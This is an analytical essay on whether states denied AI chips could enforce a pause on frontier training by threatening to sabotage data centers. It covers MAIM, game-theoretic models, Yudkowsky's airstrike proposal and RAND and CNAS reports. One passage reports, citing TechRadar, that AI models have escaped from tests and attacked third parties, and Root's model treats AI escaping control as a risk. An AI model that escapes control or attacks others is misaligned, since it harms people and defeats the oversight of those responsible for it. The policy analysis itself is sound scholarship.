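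Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. They argue that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. This would make it harder for a victim to rebuild, but even by their argument, the victim would face a long delay rather than permanent failure. A coalition enforcing a pause would also control those supply chains, so it could send the first replacement chips to its own damaged sites.

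Even a state capable of an attack deters little unless its target believes it would carry one out. The more destructive options are harder to believe. An overt strike would damage diplomatic relations and risk escalation, so a target might reasonably doubt that a government would order one. Abecassis accepts that an escalation ladder could make later threats more believable, and he is less critical of MAIM on will than on capability. MAIM's proponents have at least described how a state could prove its will, although doing so means taking the same risks that make its will doubtful.

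### Why a delay may not outweigh the prize

Abecassis argues mainly that the threat of sabotage is too weak to deter. The stakes that would drive a threatened state to sabotage its rival would also drive the rival to continue. If sabotage can only delay superintelligence, a government that believes its survival depends on having it will repair the damage and try again.

A large prize can be worth pursuing even when sabotage is likely to succeed. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 units and expects to lose 10, in wrecked equipment and future spending, if sabotage ends its project. Halting now would avoid the loss but give up the gain. If *p* is the probability that sabotage ends the project for good, halting is the better choice only when 10*p* is greater than 100(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 91 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, and a cautious government might halt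 at lower odds. But the larger the prize, the more certain sabotage must be to succeed for the threat to deter, and an attack that only delays the project leaves most of the prize in place.

A state could strengthen its threat by targeting the rival's other industries or armed forces as well as its AI project. According to Abecassis, MAIM leads to such threats if sabotage cannot guarantee that the project fails. Deterrence by denial then becomes deterrence by punishment, which strategists often consider less stable and more likely to escalate. He proposes drawing the red line earlier instead, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centers.

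Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its AI development suffers essentially the same "loss of the program" as a state that is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes. In the calculation above, this would reduce the loss from 10 to zero, and the government would have no reason to halt unless sabotage was certain to succeed.

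The two losses are not always equal, though. A government that halts keeps its buildings, chips and staff, whereas one whose data center burns down has to replace them. The gap would be especially large in an enforced pause, because a coalition that refrained from training could keep using its data centers to run existing models for paying customers. The objection is more convincing for covert sabotage that ruins a training run but leaves the equipment intact, because the coalition would then risk little more than time and electricity by attempting the run.

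Hendrycks and Khoja answer both objections by holding MAIM to a lower standard. They argue it can be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence. Threatening to sabotage projects that use the most dangerous methods would give the rival reason to choose safer ones, and spending on protection would leave less for research even if nobody attacked. If the rival fortified its sites anyway, others would at least know its intentions.

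This is a fair answer to the claim that an imperfect threat is worthless, because a slower and more careful race would be safer than a faster one. The answer is weaker for a pause, which a coalition could end by resuming training without an intelligence recursion. The excluded state would gain some time to negotiate or improve its own chips, but it would not have kept the coalition to its promise.

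The reply also does not resolve Abecassis's worry about punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected a response as robust as the one they describe. But part of that response comes after limited sabotage has failed and the rival has hardened its sites, and they do not say what these "sober next steps" would be. If denial has stopped working by then, the remaining options are largely punishment.

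The potency objection therefore still holds, but its force depends on the kind of pause. In a one-sided pause, the coalition is still pursuing the prize and may believe it is close, so threatening a delay would probably not stop it. In a two-sided pause, the coalition's own leaders have accepted that frontier training is dangerous, and those who want to restart have to overcome colleagues who think the prize may be a catastrophe. Because the coalition is already inclined to stop and sees less to gain from restarting, a much smaller loss might deter it.

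Two of the RAND critics have since proposed other ways to keep the peace. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience and want to avoid disrupting American AI progress. If a coalition made its AI industry more resilient, sabotage would do less damage and the excluded state's threat would be even weaker.

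### Whether the target would weigh the costs

The last condition is that leaders weigh the consequences, since even a strong threat can fail if they do not. Abecassis finds reasons on both sides. Governments often avoid risks even when the possible reward is large, and a high probability of losing an enormous investment or starting a conflict might stop them. This part of his analysis is the most favorable to MAIM.

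Against it, he notes that fear or ambition could lead governments to take risks they would normally refuse. Private companies do most of the development, and a government may hesitate to restrain them because that could ruin its chance of winning. Wildeford and Delaney add that politicians could portray any settlement reached under Chinese threats as giving in to blackmail, so even a government that preferred to negotiate might not dare to. Uncertainty about what AI can do might make leaders cautious, but it might also make them assume the worst about their rivals.

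Delaney has since quantified his doubts in the IAPS review. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives about a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM describes what happens. The figures are personal judgments, and they don't cover whether the resulting standoff would last. Still, Delaney co-wrote the skeptical essay, and even his estimate is far too high for either government to ignore.

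His reason for thinking that the United States might back down also qualifies the argument about potency. He points out that strategic dominance is not a priority for the American public, and that people would care much more about avoiding nuclear war if the danger became obvious. Voters may therefore value dominance much less than strategists do.

In a coalition, other governments would also weigh the threat. A member that hosted data centers but expected little share of any eventual dominance would have good reason to oppose resuming training if that made it a target. Its objections would matter only if the other members needed its consent, its territory or its part of the chip supply chain. If the United States could resume training alone, the state denied chips would have to deter Washington, whatever the other members thought.

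## The case that the threat makes war more likely

A threat of sabotage might frighten a coalition into war instead of restraining it. Rehman and colleagues raised this danger in a RAND commentary on March 13, 2025, eight days after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. They call threats to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive", but they worry mainly about how two nervous governments would behave under such threats.

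### Attacking on poor intelligence

In a later essay restating the commentary's case, Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Because AI progress is gradual, a government that had promised to act in time would have to guess when to act. Guessing too late would be especially dangerous, because a rival that had already reached superintelligence could use it to block the attack. A government that meant to carry out its threat would therefore have reason to strike early, on weak evidence.

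Its rival would know this too. Each side would search the other's projects for signs of a breakthrough, and the commentary warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The same critics say the threat is not credible. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But a threat can be dangerous without being credible, because a government that doubts an attack would succeed can still prepare for one, and its preparations can alarm the other side. The number of targets also matters less in a pause, because frontier training takes place at a few very large sites. An excluded state trying to prevent a restart would not need to hit much else unless the coalition had dispersed its chips.

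Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge of coercion with their self-defense argument. An excluded state could make this argument fairly convincingly in a one-sided pause, since the coalition would be cutting off its chips while building ever stronger models. The argument is much weaker in a two-sided pause, because the coalition would still be coercing outsiders but would not be seeking dominance. Most governments would then see an attack made on suspicion alone as aggression.

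### Fear of a shift in power

The RAND commentary makes a version of an old argument that a state expecting to fall behind may prefer to fight while it still can, especially if its rival cannot credibly promise to leave it alone later. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace this idea to Thucydides and argue that AI would strengthen the motive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war most plausible when a state will not or cannot commit in advance to not using AGI for domination. A coalition enforcing a pause would have trouble making that commitment credible even if it stopped training, because it would keep the chips that made its promise easy to break.

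AI also makes it harder for governments to agree on who is stronger. They can count aircraft and missiles, but tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. Two sides might therefore each go to war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised it. They are writing about cyberattacks in general, but covert sabotage could have the same effect if it reached military systems.

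Their discussion of nuclear weapons applies directly to a state denied chips. They think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automation would let such a state act faster but leave it much less chance to catch a mistake.

These dangers depend on what leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. They answer that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quick to shoot in a crisis. At present the fear seems weak. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. An enforced pause might change that. A coalition that cut off every advanced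 chip would be treating frontier AI as a decisive technology, and the excluded state might come to agree.

### If only missile threats remain

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, covert sabotage and cyberattacks, will keep working. Large AI projects with state backing will probably have much better security than today's companies. These projects might also use many AI systems to find and repair flaws in their software, and AI-assisted surveillance to make it harder for foreign agents to work inside. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage both stopped working, a state could enforce its red line only by threatening missile strikes.

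Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example in which one state begins hiding its frontier AI work. Its rival wrongly concludes that a particular data center is training the most advanced model yet, and considers a missile strike on it to uphold deterrence. The strike would risk nuclear war, even though the suspected training run might not exist.

The paper notes that deterrence could become unstable even if only some states lost their less escalatory options, or if sabotage still worked but did too little damage. It adds that even wars involving leading cyber powers have produced few very damaging cyberattacks.

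An excluded state would probably be among the first to lose its options short of a missile strike, such as cyberattacks. It would have fewer chips to run AI that finds security weaknesses, while the coalition would have plenty to run AI that fixes them. A two-sided pause would limit this advantage, since the coalition could use only the models it already had, but a one-sided pause would let it grow. So chip denial, if it worked as intended, could leave an excluded state with missiles as its only credible means of attack.

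The argument is a forecast about security that could prove wrong, since AI might help attackers more than defenders. The paper calls that balance unknown and does not reject deterrence outright. A race would raise the risk of nuclear escalation too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine which risk is greater.

They are more confident that deterrence would be temporary. Better algorithms and hardware, and progress in training across scattered sites, should eventually let developers surpass today's frontier without very large data centers. An excluded state would then have no obvious target. If it kept making threats anyway, they think escalation would become quite plausible.

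### Whether the standoff has a stable equilibrium

Some critics use game theory to argue that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own. They argue that nuclear deterrence has one because a state that launches first expects to be destroyed in return.

The claim is based on a game in which two states each choose whether to develop AI moderately, make an all-out bid for superintelligence, or attack the other's project. A successful bid brings an enormous, perhaps infinite, reward, while sabotage only delays the state it targets. A bid is therefore better than moderation whatever the rival does, and attacking also looks better than moderation.

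The conclusion does not follow. If bidding were always the best choice, both states would bid, and that would be an equilibrium, though a terrible one. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options, and finite payoffs, has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random. The theorem does not cover infinite rewards, but an infinite reward would make any chance of winning, however small, worth any loss, and no government reasons that way. The critics can fairly claim that the game might have no *peaceful* equilibrium.

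A formal model from RAND supports this narrower claim. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but they sabotage each other in equilibrium. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

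The result also depends heavily on the assumed payoffs, as a series of tables in *Against racing to AGI* illustrates. The numbers in them are meant only to rank the outcomes. In the first table, a state that races alone gets 4 points and the one left behind gets 0. Both get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, so racing is always the better choice. The paper then cuts the payoff for a joint race to 1, because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because being first might not bring dominance. With these payoffs, neither state gains by abandoning mutual restraint, so restraint can last, although a joint race would also be stable.

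An excluded state without chips cannot race, so the coalition only has to compare racing alone with mutual restraint. It would prefer racing alone in the first table (4 to 3) and be indifferent in the last. If its leaders were close to indifferent, even a modest chance of sabotage could persuade them to keep the pause.

These games leave out the possibility that the excluded state may not know what the coalition is doing, which matters a great deal in a pause. The table below gives invented payoffs for a simple case, with the coalition's first in each cell. The excluded state loses 10 if it is overtaken and 4 if it attacks, mostly through retaliation.

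| | Excluded state waits | Excluded state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition keeps the pause | 0, 0 | −5, −4 |
| Coalition secretly restarts | 10, −10 | −15, −4 |

Suppose first that the excluded state can see whether the coalition has restarted before deciding whether to attack. It would attack after a restart, because it would lose 4 by attacking and 10 by holding back. The coalition would foresee this and keep the pause, so nobody would attack. MAIM's proponents hope for this outcome, and it is a stable equilibrium.

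Now suppose that the excluded state cannot see whether the coalition has restarted. If the excluded state always waited, the coalition would restart. If the coalition always restarted, the excluded state would attack, but a coalition certain of attack would keep the pause, and the excluded state would then have no reason to attack. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The coalition restarts 40 percent of the time, and the excluded state attacks half the time, so in 30 percent of all cases the excluded state attacks a coalition that has kept its word.

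Different payoffs would change these percentages, but the comparison shows why intelligence gathering matters so much. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges.

### Mazarr's alternative: restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr thinks MAIM prepares for the wrong danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Discoveries would need testing and factories would need building, so many advantages would take years to matter. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one state could dominate the rest, and a preventive attack would achieve little. The more pressing dangers would be separate incidents, such as a terrorist's pathogen or an AI system that causes harm on its own.

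His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. They would also cooperate against shared dangers, such as AI-assisted biological terrorism, and avoid using new capabilities to subjugate others.
- **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as possible about AI work in China and elsewhere, and improve its ability to detect accidents and trace attacks.
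- **Continued investment.** It would keep developing and applying AI so as not to fall decisively behind, which could push it into desperate measures.
- **Resilience.** It would hide, disperse, defend and harden its AI infrastructure. It would also prepare society as a whole, with stronger cybersecurity, plans for disaster recovery and practice at working with damaged systems.

Mazarr argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's secure ability to strike back, which made attacking first futile. In his view, MAIM reverses this logic by keeping both sides exposed and constantly ready to attack.

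He admits that promises alone would not remove distrust, and that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. Leaders who expected a sudden breakthrough might still attack. Two elements of his proposal also conflict. He wants the United States to see more of China's AI work while hiding more of its own, but if China did the same, both would see less. A coalition that hid and hardened its data centers during a pause would be taking steps that MAIM's proponents warn could look like a bid for dominance.

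### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller, in a paper RAND published in April 2026, are less concerned with how quickly AGI arrives. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would try to avoid disaster and keep its long-term options open however the transition unfolds, without trying to win the race or slow it.

The Rideout strategy is inspired by developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. In Cold War usage, a force could "ride out" an attack if enough of it would survive to retaliate, so its commanders could wait until they were certain before acting. The strategy would let a government be similarly patient about AI by making the country's AI industry resilient enough to withstand disruption and by developing counters to the new weapons that a rival's AI made possible.

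A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to be helpless later, so it has less reason to attack if it is confident of surviving a rival's lead. The rival would also gain less from using its lead if its target could counter its new weapons.

Greater resilience would make war less likely, but it would also remove the threat that was supposed to hold the coalition to its promise to pause. In the table above, the excluded state threatens to attack because it would lose 10 if it were overtaken. If resilience cut that loss to 3, less than the state would lose by attacking, it would never attack, and the coalition could restart without fear of sabotage.

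### Resilience without chips

Both strategies address the United States, which has chips. An excluded state could adopt only parts of them.

Under Mazarr's plan, a state denied chips could accept a promise of restraint, gather intelligence and prepare its society for disruption. Backup power, manual controls and disaster drills do not require frontier chips. But the state could not keep up in AI development, because chip denial is meant to prevent that. The coalition would therefore be asking the state to feel secure while withholding what Mazarr considers necessary for Americans to feel secure.

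The Rideout strategy would be even harder. A state denied chips would have little AI industry to protect, so its task would be to counter the coalition's weapons. In a one-sided pause, the coalition's AI would keep improving while the excluded state's means of defense stayed roughly fixed. Its cyber defense would be especially weak, because the best way to find flaws before an AI attacker does may be to run an equally good AI. In a two-sided pause, the threat would grow more slowly, and the excluded state could prepare for models that already existed.

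If Fearon is right about countermeasures, a nuclear-armed state could instead protect its deterrent with decoys, better-hidden launchers and quieter submarines, none of which needs a frontier model. But it might also build more warheads or automate their launch, and either would worry its neighbors. A state without nuclear weapons would have far fewer options.

An analysis published by RAND argues that in some plausible scenarios, even modest advantages in resilience could let nations that "lose the sprint to advanced AI" pull ahead later, because AI accidents may spread through infrastructure and supply chains, and countries that recover quickly will then compete better. An excluded state that relied less on AI might also suffer less from such accidents. This would reassure its leaders only if they feared accidents more than deliberate domination.

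A coalition that wanted the excluded state to feel safer could help it become resilient, for example by providing AI-assisted cyber defense or selling it enough chips to run finished models but too few for frontier training. The excluded state would then depend on its adversary for protection, and would want assurance that the supply would continue during a dispute.

### Whether the race itself is to blame

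Hendrycks and Khoja accept that premature attacks, poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs all raise the odds of war. But they blame the race to superintelligence for this danger, and expect MAIM's escalation ladder and inspections to make it less volatile.

This is a reasonable comparison with an unrestrained race. Barnett and Scher would prefer a worldwide halt, but they also think a regime based on threats of sabotage would probably be safer than an arms race. They add that for the regime to be stable, each side would need enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage the other.

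Experts disagree about whether the race to AGI or the ambiguous period before AGI is the greater risk, and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes papers on both sides. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that accelerating AGI development could strengthen strategic stability. If the ambiguous period is the greater risk, a pause would prolong that period.

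Hendrycks and Khoja's reply largely holds in a one-sided pause, because the excluded state would have reason to fear the coalition's work with or without a declared threat. But chip denial would add to the danger.

A two-sided pause removes one of the worst effects of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how by comparing a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. In its nuclear case, a first strike is worth making only if the prize exceeds

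$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it does not, and *I* is a cost paid either way. If *I* is 1, *π* is 0.1 and *D* is 100, the prize has to be worth more than 910. Doubling the damage raises this to 1,810, so the prospect of a worse war makes leaders more cautious.

In the paper's AGI race, fear of disaster gives a state no reason to wait. Waiting does not make the world safer, because a rival may cause the same catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the state's decision. It would matter to the coalition under an enforced pause. If outsiders could not train frontier models, the coalition would reduce the risk by waiting, and leaders who took that risk seriously would have their own reason not to restart.

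The reply is much weaker against the danger that Rehman and colleagues describe. Even after the coalition has stopped, an excluded state could misread new construction, or an ordinary increase in computing, as a secret restart. If it attacked, it would start a war over a race that was not happening. Hendrycks and Khoja could correctly answer that the coalition might restart at any time, so the fear of a race would remain, and the excluded state's hackers and spies would probably prepare for sabotage in any case. But a public promise to attack would add to the pressure to attack, because a government that had made one would look weak if it saw suspicious activity and waited for better evidence.

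## The case for using force to uphold a pause

So far the attacker has been a state without chips, and the targets have been states that have them. Some advocates of a halt would reverse these roles, with the states enforcing the halt ready to attack anyone who breaks it.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

The best-known statement of this view is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), a TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. The article responded to an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought the pause would be better than none, but he did not sign the letter because he believed it understated the danger and asked for too little.

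Yudkowsky called instead for an international agreement to halt frontier development. If a country outside the agreement violated the halt, he wrote, signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Abecassis quotes this line at the start of his essay for MIRI. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky also wants nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that would make large training runs less likely. He concedes that this is a lot to ask, and expects policymakers to agree only if they realize that their own children will otherwise die. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

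The proposal depends on comparing the risk of human extinction with the risk of nuclear war. A strike is worth the risk only if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than the probability that it starts a nuclear war, multiplied by the badness of that war as a fraction of the badness of extinction. If a nuclear war would be a tenth as bad as extinction and a strike had a 20 percent chance of causing one, the strike would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than two percentage points. Yudkowsky could easily accept that trade because he expects everyone to die if development goes ahead, but a government that put the risk of extinction at 1 percent could not, even if the strike was certain to succeed.

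Even someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears has to show that a strike would reduce the danger. According to Abecassis, the proposal assumes that outsiders can detect and interrupt a certain level of AI progress, and that doing so would prevent smarter-than-human AI. If the violator could rebuild within a year, or if other states were still training, *r* would shrink. A coalition that bombed an outsider's data center while running larger projects of its own would leave most of the danger in place. So the argument from extinction can justify force to uphold a pause that binds both sides, but gives little support to a coalition that exempts itself.

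One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* raised a more basic objection. The commenter was alarmed that a prominent figure wanted governments to commit in advance to attacking other countries, including nuclear powers. They saw this as a reason to take seriously the warnings against naive utilitarianism, which means doing extreme things because a simple calculation of benefits appears to favor them. The worry is reasonable because nobody can measure *r* in the inequality above, and a leader who greatly overestimated it could start a needless war.

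A defender could reply that the commitment is meant to prevent strikes, since a state that believed the threat would not build the data center. This makes the policy look better than the calculation suggests, but only if outsiders believe the threat. An excluded state with nuclear weapons might well doubt that the coalition would risk nuclear retaliation to destroy a data center. If that state built one anyway, the coalition would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting the pause fail.

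### Drawing the red line at chips

An enforcer also has to decide what counts as a violation. Under MAIM, a rival would wait for an intelligence recursion before responding. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as a response could come, because very little separates permitted work, such as having AI write software, from a decisive capability, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Abecassis also thinks a rival realistically wouldn't have good enough information or decide quickly enough to respond in time.

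A developer could also approach recursion in steps so small that none seems to justify a response, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Each new model makes AI researchers somewhat faster, so a government watching for a single moment when AI takes over the research might never find one.

Moving the line back to dangerous capabilities, such as expert-level virology or advanced hacking, would not solve the problem. Frontier models tend to improve at many things at once, so a model trained to be a better programmer will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training by refining it further or giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to follow all of this through spies.

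Inspections would help, but Abecassis thinks relying on the threat of sabotage to obtain them is circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI. But that would amount to blackmail, which other states would have good reason to resist.

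The earlier red lines that Abecassis proposes in his MIRI essay, at chip fabrication or the concentration of chips, are meant to keep advanced AI development from starting at all. Monitoring these activities would be more practical than judging what a model can do, and a state could block them more reliably. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

A state that cannot import chips has a strong reason to learn to make them. If the coalition enforcing a pause drew its red line at chip fabrication, it would be threatening factories that do not train AI models and might mostly make chips for phones or cars. This line would be easier to monitor than a later one, and the threat would come early enough to matter. But an attack would be harder to justify, because the coalition would have little evidence that the state intended to build superintelligence.

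The coalition would enter the pause with the largest data centers in the world. It would therefore itself violate a rule against concentrating chips from the first day, unless the rule exempted existing sites or those open to inspection.

### A halt compared with a regime of threats

Abecassis's colleagues Barnett and Scher instead want governments to build an "Off Switch" before any halt. This would give them the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere on demand. It would include monitoring chips and enforcing restrictions, and would be useful even to governments that had not decided to halt. Barnett and Scher compare this path with three others, including one they call Threat of Sabotage.

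In a Threat of Sabotage world, AI progress is slow because countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and may do so. The regime's stability depends on countries being able to see one another's projects and sabotage them. Barnett and Scher think both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs so many chips, but either could change in ways that are hard to predict. Like MAIM, the regime also has the awkward requirement that projects be secure against criminals but not against other governments.

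Their ratings of the four paths are as follows:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

A US National Project is an American race to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles present policy, in which private companies lead and the government intervenes little. Bad lock-in means that harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

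The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and the low risk of war for a Halt assumes that the major powers have coordinated. The table has no row for an enforced pause, which would share the Halt's aim of stopping dangerous training but would rely on coercing a state that had not agreed. If that state had nuclear weapons and the coalition threatened to bomb its data centers, the high rating for war would seem more accurate than the low one.

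Barnett and Scher regard Threat of Sabotage as a situation to leave if possible. They ask what could turn it into a verified agreement, such as credible promises of non-aggression or arrangements to share benefits. They also ask how long a state would need to make its own chips or build a data center, since that determines how long denying it chips can substitute for an agreement.

### Stokes's options for a country that falls behind

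American strategists who do not want a pause have also begun to debate the use of force. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* was published on August 27, 2026, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes does not predict whether AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists and works through four phases: both superpowers are pursuing it, one is close, one has it, and both have it.

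If China were ahead, the United States would be what Stokes calls the "laggard state". Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that such a state could sabotage the leader's sites by infiltrating them physically as well as by cyberattack, and that conventional weapons would be enough to destroy data centers. Stokes treats bombing as the last resort, according to TechRadar, and warns that it would cross a major threshold in relations with China.

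The report's formal recommendations are more restrained. Stokes recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends keeping American resources out of Chinese AI, opening diplomatic channels with China and with allies, and finding a technically sound way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Unlike bombing, theft could close the gap without destroying anything, but it would also spread a dangerous technology to a second country.

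Parts of CNAS's analysis weaken the case for an early strike. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. He also finds that AGI is a guiding goal in Silicon Valley but not in China's AI community, although it is moving up Beijing's list of priorities. He allows that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, in which case the four phases would blur together and the United States might not know which one it was in.

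William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, said it would be the height of recklessness to attack Chinese data centers over what they might do in the future, and warned that an attack could start a war between two nuclear powers.

In Stokes's scenario, the United States has been trying to build AGI itself and would attack because it was losing, whereas Yudkowsky would have states attack to enforce a halt on work they had all given up. The difference matters because Stokes's laggard closely resembles a state denied chips, which is also behind, fears what the leader might do, and would be kept from catching up by the denial. If an American strategist can list sabotage and bombing as options for a country in that position, officials in Beijing can do the same.

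### Whether an excluded state could claim the same right

TechRadar put this objection to Stokes by asking why anyone should trust the United States with AGI if nobody can trust China, and whether China would be justified in bombing American data centers to preserve itself. The article also points out that American companies' models have repeatedly escaped from tests and attacked third parties, so a foreign government could cite actual incidents as well as hypothetical dangers.

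The objection is strongest against a one-sided pause. A coalition that keeps training its own models while striking others for training theirs cannot appeal to a general rule, only to its preference about who should win. An excluded state would have no reason to stake its survival on a claim that the coalition's developers are more careful or its governments more trustworthy.

Suppose that in a two-sided pause, the coalition declares a rule that frontier training anywhere endangers everyone and that states may use force to stop it. If the coalition then resumes training, its own data centers would be legitimate targets under that rule. The earlier calculation would also favor the excluded state, because the restart might be the only frontier training under way, and stopping it would then remove more of the danger than stopping one project among many.

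The coalition might reply that only signatories may enforce the agreement. This would be hard to defend, because the coalition would be holding the excluded state to a rule it never accepted while denying it the rule's protection.

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 shows how other governments may react when a state appoints itself an enforcer. Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel had stayed outside the treaty. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a breach of the UN Charter. That precedent would count equally against an excluded state or a coalition that bombed a data center on its own authority. But the condemnation came only after the raid, and Israel faced no serious punishment.

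A declared right to strike violators would give the excluded state an argument for attacking, though not necessarily the means or the will. The argument might still affect whether third countries joined in retaliation, since they would know that the victim had announced the rule under which it was attacked.

### What an equal rule would require

Defenders of a halt argue that enforcing a rule that applies equally to everyone is different from bidding for dominance, even if both are done with the same missiles, because the enforcing state gives up what it denies to others instead of keeping it for itself. If superintelligence would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes, the rule protects even the state that breaks it. On this view, if the coalition restarted development and an excluded state attacked its data centers, that state would be upholding the halt, and a consistent defender would have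 to accept the attack as legitimate.

Few governments would be that consistent. To make the rule equal, the coalition would have to say publicly that other states could attack its territory if it cheated, which would be hard for any elected leader. It would also have to stop its own AI training and count its chips by the same standard it applied to outsiders. If the red line were the concentration of computing power, it would have to disperse its largest clusters, shut them down or open them to inspectors. The excluded state would need a way to check compliance, because a right to punish violations is of little use if it cannot detect them.

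Somebody would also have to decide when a violation had occurred. If the coalition judged every case, the excluded state would expect it to favor its own members over outsiders. If each state judged for itself, a mistaken suspicion could lead directly to an attack. A joint body could hear the evidence first, but if the states with the most chips could veto the use of force against themselves, as permanent members of the UN Security Council can, they would be exempt.

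Even a fair procedure would leave the two sides with unequal power to enforce its decisions. The coalition could respond to a violation by tightening the supply of chips long before it considered bombing. The excluded state would have only sabotage or missiles, and it would have to act faster because the coalition's breakout time would be shorter. If the coalition also buried its data centers, the excluded state would be mostly unable to use its right to enforce the rule. A coalition that wanted the rule to apply equally would therefore have to leave its own sites exposed, much as MAIM's proponents advise for other reasons.

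The simplest way to reduce the inequality would be to let the excluded state join. It would accept the same limits on training and, in return, receive a say in judging violations and chips for running existing models under inspection. Abecassis suggests combining threats with inducements and credible assurances that others will share the benefits of AI. Such an offer would give the coalition a much better claim to be enforcing a common rule, because a state that refused would have excluded itself. But the coalition would have to give chips to the state it trusted least and rely on inspectors to make sure that state never used them for training.

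## Would a state cut off from chips choose to attack?

An excluded state able to wreck a data center would attack only if it judged that better than living with the coalition's lead. War harms both sides, so two governments that agreed on who would win could avoid the harm by settling on that result without fighting. Governments sometimes fail to do this, and one of political scientists' explanations, the commitment problem, closely fits an enforced pause.

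### Why a state may fight before it falls behind

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why states go to war. Governments may hide or exaggerate their strength, so that each expects to do well in a war. They may also be unable to commit to keeping a deal, even one that both sides prefer to fighting.

This inability to commit can lead to a preventive war. Suppose a rising state expects to be much stronger next year. It could try to keep the peace by promising its declining rival good terms. But once it is stronger it will gain by demanding more, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. The declining state foresees this and may decide to fight while its chances are better. In Fearon's account, it may do so even if the rising state would never invade, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

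An attack could happen even if neither government is greedy or mistaken. A state cut off from chips might attack a coalition that sincerely intends to use its AI peacefully, because the coalition's intentions today do not limit what it could demand once nobody could resist it.

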